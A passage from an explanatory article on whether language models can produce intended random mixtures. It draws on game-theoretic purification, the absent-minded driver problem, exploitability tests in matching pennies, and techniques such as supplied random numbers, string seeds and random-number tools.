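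Foster's results at unequal probabilities match the second pattern. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8 never chose the less likely letter in 480 replies per target, so its true frequency at each target was very probably below about 0.6 percent. The letter's probability at any cut, averaged over runs, equals that overall frequency, so at most about 1.2 percent of runs can have a partial text that gives the letter an even chance. Resampling would therefore produce almost flat curves. Gemma 4's play as Row in the matching-pennies game was nearly as uniform at the two larger prize multipliers, where it chose Top in all 40 replies for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt.

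The reasoning text can matter even when the curves are flat. Every correct multiplication of 17 by 23 gives 391, but the calculation is still needed to find the answer. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 sometimes chose the less likely letter. The prompt fixed the outcome in that every reasoning path led to it, but the model may have needed the reasoning, or the instruction to reason, to reach it.

A model can also lean toward an answer early and still be influenced by the reasoning text on the same task. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in at most 20 percent of cases for 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the text. But on a task about anachronisms, where their probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly in advance, every model changed its answer more than half the time when given reasoning with a deliberate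 mistake.

A prompt can likewise bias the choice and leave the sampled text to settle it. When the stated probability was one half, Qwen3.8 with reasoning chose the named letter in about 77 percent of replies. If that rate comes from a single version of the prompt, each run starts with a bias, and either the reasoning text or the final answer token decides the outcome. If the rate is pooled over several versions, it could also arise because each version fixes the choice, but not always on the same letter. Nested sampling within each version would distinguish these cases.

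### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have resampled partial reasoning texts in a task with stated probabilities. Foster, like Yang and Zhang, recorded only complete replies. The experiments above concern factual questions, refusals, tool use and hiring, where a model has reason to prefer one answer. Their results may not apply to choices where the prompt asks for variation.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) prints a complete reply that could be used for such an experiment. Llama-3.1 was asked to output "1" with probability 75 percent, and the prompt stated that the model had no random number generator. The model considered flipping a fair coin three times, looked for another method because the probability was not 50/50, and then wrote that it would choose a number in the first interval, without having made any random draw. Cutting the text just before that statement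 and having the model continue it 200 times would show whether it sometimes chose the other interval. If it did so in about a quarter of the continuations, the statement would be acting as the random draw. If it almost never did, cutting the text earlier would show whether the choice was open at any point.

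## Can varying arguments produce the right mixture over many decisions?

A model could choose between A and B at the intended rates even if every run of a prompt ends in a firm conclusion and the reasoning never makes a random draw. If 30 percent of runs happen to produce a convincing argument for A, the model chooses A 30 percent of the time, and an opponent who sees only the choices cannot distinguish it from a player who picks A at random with 30 percent probability. Game theory has a precise version of this idea, which is the best reason to think that a model could mix well through varying arguments alone.

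### Definite choices that add up to a mixture

In a mixed equilibrium, both actions give a player the same expected payoff, so the player has no reason to keep to the required probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi addressed this puzzle in 1973 with what is now called the purification theorem. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, for reasons the opponent cannot see. Each player then almost always has one action that is strictly better and takes it, but the choices look random to the opponent. Harsanyi proved that in almost every game, a mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which nobody randomizes, as these variations shrink to zero.

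One example is matching pennies with unequal prizes. With a base prize of $100 and a large prize of $400 for Row (k = 4), Row should play Top half the time and Column should play Left a quarter of the time. Suppose each player also has a private bonus, drawn uniformly between −$10 and $10 before each game. Row receives its bonus if it plays Top, and Column if it plays Left.

If Row plays Top with probability p, Right earns Column $100 × (2p − 1) more than Left, so Column plays Left only when its bonus exceeds that amount. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row $100 × (4q − 1) more than Bottom, so Row plays Top when its bonus and this difference total more than zero. Neither player randomizes, since each one's bonus determines its move. Only one pair of probabilities satisfies both rules. Column plays Left when its bonus is above about $4.98, which happens 25.1 percent of the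 time, and Row plays Top when its bonus is above about −$0.50, which happens 52.5 percent of the time. With bonuses between −$1 and $1, the frequencies are 25.0 percent for Left and 50.2 percent for Top.

Column compares its bonus with what each action is worth given Row's behaviour, so its cut-off moves when Row's behaviour changes. If Row's large prize rises to $800, the equilibrium probability of Left falls to 12.5 percent, although Column's own prizes have not changed. In the game with $10 bonuses, Row now plays Top slightly more often, which raises Column's cut-off to about $7.48. Column then plays Left 12.6 percent of the time, even though the distribution of the bonuses is the same as before.

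The theorem still requires the private reasons to be independent between the players, hidden from the opponent, and continuously varying. If Column's bonus were always either $10 or −$10, with equal chances, a cut-off could produce Left in 0, 50 or 100 percent of games, but not in 25 percent. The economists Greinecker and Podczeck describe a second family of purification results, which starts from private information instead of disturbed payoffs. These results similarly require the information to have an atomless distribution, meaning that no single value has a positive probability.

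Reasoning paths meet some of these conditions well. An opponent does not see them, separate calls generate them independently, and they vary so much that two runs almost never produce the same text. In principle, someone could sort all the possible texts into two groups with total probabilities of exactly 25 and 75 percent.

However, a model that chooses Left because its reasoning turned to joint earnings has not compared that reason with a cut-off set by Row's behaviour. The frequency of Left then depends on how often the argument comes up and how often it determines the choice, both of which result from training and the prompt's wording. Harsanyi's theorem establishes that suitable cut-offs exist, but not that a player with varying reasons will find them.

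Repeated play against one opponent raises a further difficulty. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, by Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, studies a game in which each player receives a new private payoff shock every round. It considers a class of mixed equilibria in which players respond only to the previous round. For almost all distributions of the shocks, these equilibria are not the limit of definite choices by players with equally short memories. The conclusion changes if players can remember all past rounds, but a model answering in separate conversations cannot.

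### A share near the target that does not follow it

Column's choices in Foster's game are a good test because the equilibrium probability of choosing Left falls by half when k rises from 4 to 8. The table shows the percentage of replies that were Left at the $100 base prize, with reasoning on and no outside source of random numbers.

| | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25.0 | 12.5 |
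| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.3 | 32.5 |
| Nemotron | 47.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |

Haiku looks like the best candidate for purification. In the replies that Foster read, it chose Left when its reasoning relied on joint earnings and Right when it relied on the larger equilibrium probability. Across all three base prizes, two replies to the same prompt agreed 69 percent of the time at k = 4 and 73 percent at k = 8, about as often as they would if Haiku chose independently each time with its overall frequencies.

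But Haiku chose Left in 23 of 120 replies at each multiplier, while in equilibrium it would have done so in about 30 at the first and 15 at the second. Samples this small could hide a drop of a few percentage points, but probably not one of 12.5 points, since the standard error of the difference is about 5. The larger sample from all three base prizes gives 19.4 and 16.7 percent, which is still a much smaller drop than in equilibrium.

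A constant 19 percent lies between the two targets, so it is never far from either. It would equal the target at a multiplier of about 5.2, and an experimenter who tested only that game would conclude that Haiku plays the equilibrium.

Luna comes closer to the opposite case. Across the three base prizes, its share of Left fell from 33.6 to 23.1 percent between the two multipliers. This was nearly the required drop, but the share was roughly 10 points too high at both. Even this response is doubtful, because Luna's share also changed with the base prize, which has no effect on the equilibrium. At k = 8, Luna chose Left in 17.5 percent of replies at $10, 32.5 percent at $100 and 19.2 percent at $1,000.

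Haiku's share might stay the same because doubling k makes the arguments for both Left and Right look stronger. For Left, the largest joint total rises from $500 to $900, while the other outcomes still total $300. For Right, the equilibrium probability rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. Equilibrium therefore requires the model to choose Left less often, but there is no reason to expect it to weigh the two arguments in the proportion that would produce this change.

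Gemini's play as Row shows the same problem in a different form. At k = 4 it chose Top in 63.9 percent of replies, fairly close to the required 50 percent, and it varied its choice within prompts, since two replies to the same prompt agreed only 57 percent of the time. At k = 8 the required rate is still 50 percent, but Gemini chose Top 98.9 percent of the time. Top was now the better choice if Gemini put the chance of Column playing Left above 12.5 percent, compared with 25 percent at k = 4.

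*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) adds this kind of limit to game theory. Players choose prompts instead of actions, and a fixed language model converts each prompt into a probability for every action. The available prompts may not produce every possible set of probabilities. Against a given opponent, a player who chooses among prompts can therefore do no better than one who chooses probabilities freely, and may do worse.

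Zhu also shows that an equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many prompts and may randomize among them. Suppose one prompt leads to Left in 2 percent of runs and another in 60 percent. Using the second for about 40 percent of decisions brings the overall frequency of Left to 25 percent. The extra randomness comes from whatever selects the prompt. If every prompt led to Left less than 20 percent of the time, no mix of them would reach 25 percent.

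### Averages that hide fixed choices

At k = 2, both players should choose each action half the time, and all six models came close in Foster's pooled data. This doesn't show that the models mixed their actions. With this multiplier, swapping both players' actions leaves the game unchanged, so the 12 versions of the prompt form pairs with identical wording. Within each pair, the letter J might stand for Top in one version and Bottom in the other. A model that always answered J would then count as choosing Top in the first and Bottom in the second, averaging exactly 50 percent.

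The next table separates the versions by listing order, which shows how the models were choosing. It gives the percentage of Column replies that chose Left at k = 2 and the $100 base prize.

| Model | Left listed first | Left listed second | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 10 | 52 |
| Gemma 4 | 89 | 12 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82 | 15 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8 | 67 | 36 | 51 |
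| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63 | 47 | 55 |

The last column is almost the same for all six models, even though the order of the list determined Nemotron's choices and Gemini's varied a good deal in both orders. When playing as Row, every model came close to choosing by list order alone. Nemotron chose the first-listed action in 1,438 of 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

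An average can also be misleading when the design does not force it to be. At k = 4 and the $100 base prize, Gemma 4, playing Row and answering immediately, chose Top in 50.0 percent of replies, exactly the equilibrium probability. But it chose Top in all 240 replies where the prompt listed Top first and in none of the 240 where the prompt listed it second. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 was just as predictable within a prompt, but it chose Top almost every time in both orders, so the average no longer resembled a mixture.

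A simple check is to compare pairs of replies to the same version. If a model chooses an action with probability p in each independent run, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50 percent at p = ½. For Row at k = 2, Foster found agreement between 94 and 100 percent in all six models with reasoning. The check doesn't require knowing which prompt features matter, so it would detect fixed choices that depended on a font or a date just as well as those that depended on listing order.

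The same confusion occurs in research on people. In laboratory games with mixed equilibria, Foster notes, the frequencies for a whole group of subjects often approach equilibrium while individual subjects depart from it. These departures do harm only when the opponent can recognise individuals. If the opponent meets a different, unidentified person in each game, a group in which a quarter of the members always play Left is as unpredictable as one whose members each play Left with probability one quarter. For a language model, a prompt can be the equivalent of an individual subject. A business that uses a single prompt template gets the behaviour for that template, not the average over 12 versions.

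The business could shuffle the list before every call and hide the order from the opponent. A model that always chose the first option would then produce a perfect 50/50 mixture. This would literally be purification, since the hidden order would be a private reason for each definite choice. However, the randomness would come from the shuffling program.

### One draw for each decision or one for each agent

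So far, each decision has had its own reasoning text. An agent may instead reason once, write down its decision, and follow that note later. The choice still depends on chance, but one random draw determines all the later decisions.

The absent-minded driver problem, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), shows how much this can matter. A driver on a highway can take either of two exits or drive past both. Leaving at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1. The exits look identical, and the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

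If he continues with probability c at each exit, independently, he leaves at the second exit with probability c(1 − c) and passes both with probability c². His expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

This is highest at c = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. If he instead makes one random draw and applies the result at both exits, he either leaves at the first, for a payoff of 0, or passes both, for a payoff of 1. He can never leave at the second exit, which is worth 4, so his expected payoff is c.

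| Probability of continuing | Fresh draw at each exit | One draw for both exits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A driver who draws once and follows the result at every exit does worse than one who always continues, whatever the odds. If the driver draws again at each exit, even a little variation helps, and continuing 95 percent of the time earns 1.09 on average. Counting the drivers who continue at the first exit would not show which method they used. At the best probability, two thirds would continue under either method, but those who drew only once would earn half as much on average.

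A language model in the driver's position would see the same prompt at both exits. If it reasons from scratch in a separate conversation at each exit, its choices are independent and the middle column applies. If it reads the same saved reasoning at both exits, and that reasoning determines its choice, the right-hand column applies.

Intermediate cases are possible too. Suppose the model saves a partial text and completes the reasoning afresh at each exit. Let C be the probability of continuing after a given partial text, with average m over all the partial texts it might have saved. The expected payoff is

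4m − 3m² − 3·Var(C)

The first two terms are the payoff from fully independent choices. The last term is three times the variance between the saved texts, the same quantity that nested sampling estimates for complete reasoning paths. When every saved text makes the choice certain and m = ⅔, the variance is 2/9 and the payoff falls from 4/3 to 2/3. Variation that arises after the saved part does not reduce the payoff.

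Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in what the driver should think when he reaches an exit, a puzzle often called the paradox of the absentminded driver. If he has planned to continue at every exit, he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving then gives an average payoff of 2, more than the plan's 1, so he wants to change his mind. But if he would leave at any exit, he can only be at the first, where he ought to continue, which leads him back to the original plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning stage and at the exit differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency when the problem is analyzed carefully.

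This dispute matters less for a model that reasons its way to a definite choice, because any argument that settles the choice at the first exit is also available at the second. If the model finds the same argument convincing every time, it makes the same choice at both exits and earns 0 or 1, however good the argument is.

This example depends on the driver's forgetfulness. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that for players who remember everything they previously did and knew, choosing a complete plan at random once can produce the same outcomes as choosing an action at random at each decision. A complete plan can specify different actions at different points, so a driver who could count exits would plan to leave at the second and earn 4 without randomizing.

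An agent facing an opponent also needs fresh draws. A security agent might reason once, pick one of four servers with equal odds, and then inspect that server on every request. The first attack would succeed 75 percent of the time, the lowest rate any defender can achieve, but an attacker who had seen one inspection would then succeed every time. Across a thousand such agents, each server would still receive about a quarter of the inspections.

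### What an opponent can gain

Sampling each decision independently does not protect a defender from exploitation if the sampling probabilities are badly wrong. In the patrol test by Gu and colleagues, each of the 1,024 requests was a separate call, and the prompt warned of an adaptive attacker. The attacker's calculated success rate was still 96.6 percent against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 75 percent against an ideal defender.

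No attacker took part, and the calculation assumes that the attacker knows how often the model inspects each server. An attacker could learn this easily. With an ideal defender, the chance that at least one server goes uninspected in 20 requests is only about 1 percent, whereas a server that a model inspects once in a thousand requests would almost certainly go uninspected in 20.

The calculation also slightly favours the attacker, because it uses the same calls to find the weakest server and to measure how weak it is. Even a uniform defender would show some imbalance in 1,024 requests, so the calculation would give an attack success rate of about 77 percent. This bias is negligible next to rates of 96.6 or 99.9 percent, but in a closer comparison it could make a gain appear where none exists.

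To avoid this bias, Foster randomly splits the model's replies to each version of the game prompt into two halves. He uses the first half to find the single action that would have earned an opponent the most, then calculates what that action earns against the second half. If a model mixes perfectly, chance may make either action look better in the first half, but on average neither brings any gain in the second. Each half has 20 replies for an open-weight model but only five for a commercial one, so the estimates for commercial models are less precise.

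The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game, with 95 percent confidence intervals. In the last column, the model could call an external randomizer, a tool that returns a fresh random number.

| Model | Reasoning alone | Randomizer available |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
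| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

When the models use reasoning alone, an opponent could exploit every one of them. Most of the gains come from Row almost always choosing Top, which lets an opponent earn about a third more than in equilibrium by always playing Right.

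Nemotron's figure is much larger because it tends to choose the first-listed action as Column. When Left comes first, Row can play Top and collect the large prize almost every time. At k = 8 this is worth eight times the base prize, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 1.875 times. Nemotron plays Left 47 percent of the time overall, but an opponent could easily predict its choice in each version.

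These percentages measure the opponent's gain, which is not the same as the model's loss, because the prizes do not add up to a constant. The next table shows the difference for Haiku and Gemini as Column, using their shares of Left at the $100 base prize and assuming that Row knows those shares and responds optimally.

| Column's share of Left | k | Row's best response | Row's gain over equilibrium | Column's average earnings |
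|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2% (Haiku) | 4 | Bottom | 3% | $119 |
| 19.2% (Haiku) | 8 | Top | 25% | $181 |
| 0% (Gemini) | 4 | Bottom | 14% | $100 |
| 0% (Gemini) | 8 | Bottom | 7% | $100 |

In equilibrium, Column earns $150 in both games. Haiku's constant share is too low at k = 4, so Row plays Bottom and Haiku earns $31 less than in equilibrium. At k = 8 the same share is too high, so Row goes for the large prize and Haiku happens to earn $31 more. In both games, a miss of under 7 percentage points makes one action clearly better for Row. Gemini, which never played Left, gives Row less at k = 8 than Haiku does but earns much less itself. The patrol problem doesn't have this ambiguity, because every extra successful attack is a loss to the defender.

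The randomizer reduced the gains of all six fitted opponents, and for Haiku and Luna the remaining gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An opponent fitted to five replies often picks the wrong action, so one who knew the model's exact probabilities for each prompt might gain more. Foster therefore also calculated bounds on that opponent's gain. For Haiku with the randomizer, they run from 0 to 14.3 percent, so Haiku may still be exploitable.

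Nemotron's remaining 13.7 percent shows that a model with genuine random numbers can still play the wrong mixture if it aims for the wrong probabilities. Nemotron requested a number in 94 percent of its decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, but as Column at k = 8 it chose Left about 31 percent of the time, when equilibrium requires 12.5 percent. When Column plays Left that often, Row can earn about 68 percent more than in equilibrium by playing Top. Nemotron's play as Column at k = 8 accounts for most of its 13.7 percent average.

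Foster's opponent studies a fixed set of replies and then commits to one action, so his test does not measure how quickly a real opponent would learn during play, or whether the model would notice and adapt. The test may also understate the danger when an opponent can practise on other copies of the same model. Two copies given the same prompt chose the same action at least 90 percent of the time when playing Row with reasoning alone, in every case except Gemini's at k = 4.

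## When does reasoning carry out the intended probabilities?

Reasoning can produce the intended probabilities when it applies a fixed rule to a random number. Suppose a prompt asks for A with probability 30 percent, and a program adds a new random number between 0 and 1 to the conversation in each run. If the model chooses A whenever the number is below 0.30 and B otherwise, it chooses A in 30 percent of runs. The wording and length of the reasoning may vary between runs, but the same number leads to the same choice.

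Each reasoning path still makes the choice nearly certain, but the program now sets how often each kind of path occurs. Numbers below 0.30 come up in 30 percent of runs, so the paths that lead to A have a combined probability of 30 percent. If the prompt specifies 40 percent instead, the cut-off becomes 0.40 and the combined probability rises to 40 percent.

Occasional errors do little harm if they are equally likely for every number. A model that misapplies the rule in 2 percent of runs would choose A 30.8 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. Errors that favor one option do more harm. If the model chooses B for half of the numbers that should give A, because B is the more likely option, the frequency of A falls to 15 percent. The model also has to choose the rule before it sees the number. "A if the number is below 0.30" and "A if it is at least 0.70" give the same odds, but a model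 that picked between these rules afterwards could choose B every time, since no number satisfies both.

### Converting a supplied number

Gu and colleagues tested this by putting a random number in the prompt. In one example, they gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and asked it to choose uniformly among seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal intervals and chose purple, the fifth colour. It then checked the result by multiplying the number by 7 and rounding down.

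Of six sizes of Qwen3, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed a statistical test of fit when the target was a uniform digit from 0 to 9, and the four with 4 billion or more passed. Those four all had the same p-value, 0.23, as they would if each had converted the same supplied numbers without error. Converting to a normal distribution takes harder arithmetic, and only the models with 8 billion parameters or more passed that test. Qwen3-32B also handled unequal probabilities of 20, 40, 30 and 10 percent for four directions. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B fail badly when they have to pick a digit without a supplied number, so they lack the random input rather than the arithmetic.

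A pseudo-random number generator is a program that turns a starting number, called a seed, into random-looking output. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of such a generator, with a different seed in each prompt, and had them work through it without running it. Qwen3-8B reached the correct digit 97.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3 percent. When the models had to invent the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned. No fixed calculation can remove this bias, because if a model writes 42 as its seed in 60 percent of runs, at least 60 percent of runs end in the same output.

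Code tools can also fail because of how they are seeded. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the results repeated, apparently because the software environment started every run from the same seed. Telling the model to seed the random number generator, for example from the current time, solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers.

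### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba propose a prompting method, String Seed of Thought, that needs no outside number. They instruct the model to write a random-looking string and then compute its choice from the string. For a 30 percent chance of A, the model could add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by 10, and choose A if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. The characters of "k7#Q" have the codes 107, 55, 35 and 81, which add up to 278. The remainder is 8, so the model chooses B.

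The prompt lets the model choose how to do the calculation. In 1,200 replies from DeepSeek-R1, Misaki and Akiba found two main methods. For equal probabilities, the model mostly added the codes and took a remainder, as above. For unequal ones, it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so the result also depends on the order of the characters.

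They compared the method with a plain prompt on five models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives 1,000 times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the choice frequencies and the target, so zero means an exact match. Each figure is an average over ten sets of 100 runs. The target is heads 30 percent of the time for the coin, and 36 percent for one option and 8 percent for each of the others in the nine-option task.

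| Model | Coin, plain prompt | Coin, string first | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, string first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |

A pseudo-random generator scored 1.9 on the coin and 13.7 on the nine options, because 100 draws rarely match a target exactly. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 117.3 on the coin in all ten sets, the same score as answering tails every time. With the string, the long-reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to the generator. The method worked less well for o4-mini-high, whose score of 13.1 on the coin corresponds to a miss of roughly 14 percentage points.

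Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten bots designed to exploit patterns. The bots could see both players' earlier moves, but the model could not. In 100-game matches, the model's average score stayed near zero when it used the string and was lower when the prompt only told it to choose at random.

Supplying a fresh random string in the prompt also improved DeepSeek-R1's choices, although the model did better with its own strings when the probabilities were unequal. Misaki and Akiba suggest that the model writes strings it can work with more easily. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses a version of the prompt that supplies the string and forbids the model to write its own.

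### What longer reasoning adds

Misaki and Akiba studied the effect of reasoning length using s1.1-32B, whose reasoning they could cut short or force to continue. The model generated 1,000 numbers from 0 to 127 at each length. The distribution of the numbers became much more uniform as the reasoning grew from 512 to 30,000 tokens.

They also had the model write 100 strings in sequence at temperature zero. With longer reasoning, the strings became more complex, meaning a compression program could shrink them less. But a complex string can still be predictable. In separate conversations at temperature zero, the same prompt would produce the same string and therefore the same choice every time, barring small numerical differences in the computation.

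Longer reasoning does not reliably help when the model has no string to compute from. *Flipping Against All Odds* asked models to write up to 500 words of reasoning before answering 0 or 1 according to a stated probability. Longer reasoning made Llama-3.1 slightly more accurate but did not consistently improve the GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 models.

### Why weakly random characters can be enough

The individual characters of the string don't have to be very random. Suppose the model turns each of n characters into a bit, 1 or 0, and chooses A if the bits add up to an even number. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability p, then

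P(even) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

To derive the formula, we can count an even total as +1 and an odd total as −1. Adding a 1 flips the sign and adding a 0 leaves it unchanged, so each bit multiplies this ±1 value by 1 − 2p on average. Because the bits are independent, these averages multiply, so P(even) − P(odd) = (1 − 2p)ⁿ. Combining this with P(even) + P(odd) = 1 gives the formula.

If each bit is 1 only 20 percent of the time, the total is even with probability 80 percent for one bit, 68 percent for two, about 54 percent for five, and 50.3 percent for ten. For unequal odds, the model could add up the bits in seven separate stretches of the string, record whether each total is even or odd, and read the seven results as a binary number from 0 to 127. Choosing A when the number is below 38 gives A a probability of about 29.7 percent.

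The calculation assumes that the characters are independent, but a language model generates each character in response to the ones before, so independence isn't guaranteed. Suppose the last bit has an 80 percent chance of being 0 when the running total is even, and an 80 percent chance of being 1 when it is odd. Each value always has at least a 20 percent chance, yet the final total is even 80 percent of the time, however long the string is. Misaki and Akiba's guarantee for adding codes and taking a remainder also assumes independent characters, and for two options it reduces to the parity formula. They also prove a guarantee that allows dependence between characters, but it requires a hash function drawn at random from a suitable family, though one function can serve for all responses.

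A likely reason that strings succeed where invented seeds fail is that a string contains many uncertain characters. Writing a familiar seed such as 42 is close to a single choice, which a model can make the same way in most runs. The requested strings are longer. The prompt in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, requires exactly 16 characters. Even if the model had an 80 percent chance of writing its most likely character in each position, independently of the others, the most common string would appear in under 3 percent of runs.

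The advantage disappears if the model ignores most of the string. Misaki and Akiba describe a failure in which QwQ-32B used only the first character, which tended to be the same from run to run. They also found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may make mistakes in the calculation. The experiments on seeds and those on strings mostly used different models and prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of length.

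### Giving the model a random-number tool

Foster offered his six models an external randomizer that returned numbers between 0 and 1. The prompt let each model decide whether to request a number, how to use it and which letter to choose. In the stated-probability task, every model requested a number in more than 99 percent of decisions. Their mean errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about as much error as chance alone would produce.

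With the tool, Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter 663 times across the unequal targets and Qwen3.8 chose it 667 times, where exact sampling would give about 666. Without the tool, neither model ever chose it. Depending on the model, 95 to 99.6 percent of decisions followed the rule of choosing the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability. Nearly all the others fitted the mirror-image rule, which uses the top of the range instead. A model could have biased its choices by switching rules after seeing a number, but the frequencies show no sign of this.

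Without the tool, Gemma 4 and Nemotron often described imagined draws and still chose the more likely letter. With the tool, both regularly accepted numbers that pointed to the less likely letter. The problem therefore seems to be how the models invent draws, since they follow the results of real ones.

The tool helped less in the matching-pennies game, where the prompt does not give the probabilities or ask for a random choice. The table compares mean errors in the two tasks. The last column shows how often the model requested a number in games where Row's large prize was four or eight times the base prize.

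| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, tool | Game, no tool | Game, tool | Game decisions with a draw (k = 4 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 4.8 | 85% |
| Nemotron | 18.7 | 1.0 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 17.1 | 12.0 | 62% |
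| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 19.1 | 7% |

Gemma 4 used the tool to draw a number in 98 percent of decisions at k = 2, where the prizes give no reason to prefer either action. At k = 4 and k = 8 it did so in only 7 percent, and as Row it still chose Top at least 96 percent of the time. When the model's reasoning could favor one action, it usually did not draw a number, so the tool could not affect the choice. Similarly, Gemini drew a number in every decision at k = 2 but in only 38 percent at k = 8.

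Requesting a number does not guarantee the right mixture either. As Column at k = 4, Gemini drew a number in 287 of 360 decisions but chose Left in only 3.6 percent of the 360. If it had given Left the equilibrium probability of 25 percent whenever it drew, it would have chosen Left in at least about 20 percent of all decisions. Gemini must have assigned Left a much lower probability or disregarded many of the draws. Nemotron also drew a number almost every time, but it played Left too often.

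When the models had the tool, they also saw a paragraph describing it and got an extra turn after each draw, and either could account for some of the difference from the runs without the tool. The models also chose when to draw, so comparing decisions with and without a draw would not isolate the effect of the number.

### Accepting or rejecting a supplied outcome

*Flipping Against All Odds* introduces verbalized rejection sampling, which leaves part of the random choice to the model. A program first draws a candidate answer, for example by flipping a fair coin. The prompt gives the model this candidate, the probabilities used to draw it and the target probabilities, and the model accepts or rejects the candidate. If the model rejects it, the program draws again.

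To produce 30 percent ones from candidates generated by a fair coin, the standard method accepts every 0 and accepts each 1 with probability 3/7, or about 43 percent. The accepted answers then contain ones and zeros in a ratio of three to seven. If the model instead accepts ones 53 percent of the time, their final share is 34.6 percent, so an error of about 10 percentage points in the acceptance rate changes the final share by less than 5 points. But the share drops to zero if the model rejects every 1 and rises to half if it accepts them all.

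Across 101 targets and four prompt wordings, the average error for four models fell from 16–21 percentage points to 5–11. A perfect sampler would have an average error of about 3 points with 100 runs per target. The method still requires the model to vary its decision on some candidates, whereas a model given a uniform random number doesn't have to decide anything at random.

### Seeing earlier choices

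Models could also try to reach the right frequencies by tracking their earlier choices. Foster tested this with sequences of ten decisions in which the prompt listed the previous choices. At a stated probability of one half, five of the six models moved to within 5 percentage points of the target. They did so by switching letters 80 to 99 percent of the time, so an opponent who saw one choice could usually predict the next. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent choices would produce an even split in only about 12.

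At a target of one third, 44 of Gemma 4's 48 sequences and 41 of Qwen3.8's contained the named letter three times. With independent choices, only about 12 would for each model. Once a model has filled a quota like this, an opponent can predict its remaining choices. The two models almost never chose the less likely letter in the first decision of a sequence, so the method would not help with a single decision. At unequal probabilities, the other four models still chose the more likely letter nearly every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the less likely one 5 times in 960 decisions, instead of the expected 166.

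Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could produce roughly uniform digits when it saw all its earlier digits, but it tended to avoid recent values. When it saw only the last digit, it mostly switched between 7 and either 1 or 2. When asked for 1,024 values in a single reply, it sometimes produced a pattern that repeated every ten values.

### Deciding to randomize

In Foster's game, a model must recognise that it should randomize, choose the right probabilities, and then carry them out. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) studied the decision to randomize separately by supplying the random choice. Two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and play one unused horse per round. The faster horse earns a point, and equal horses split it. If a player picks at random from the remaining horses, no opponent can gain an advantage on average. Before each round,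 the program privately offered each model a random horse, which the model could use or ignore.

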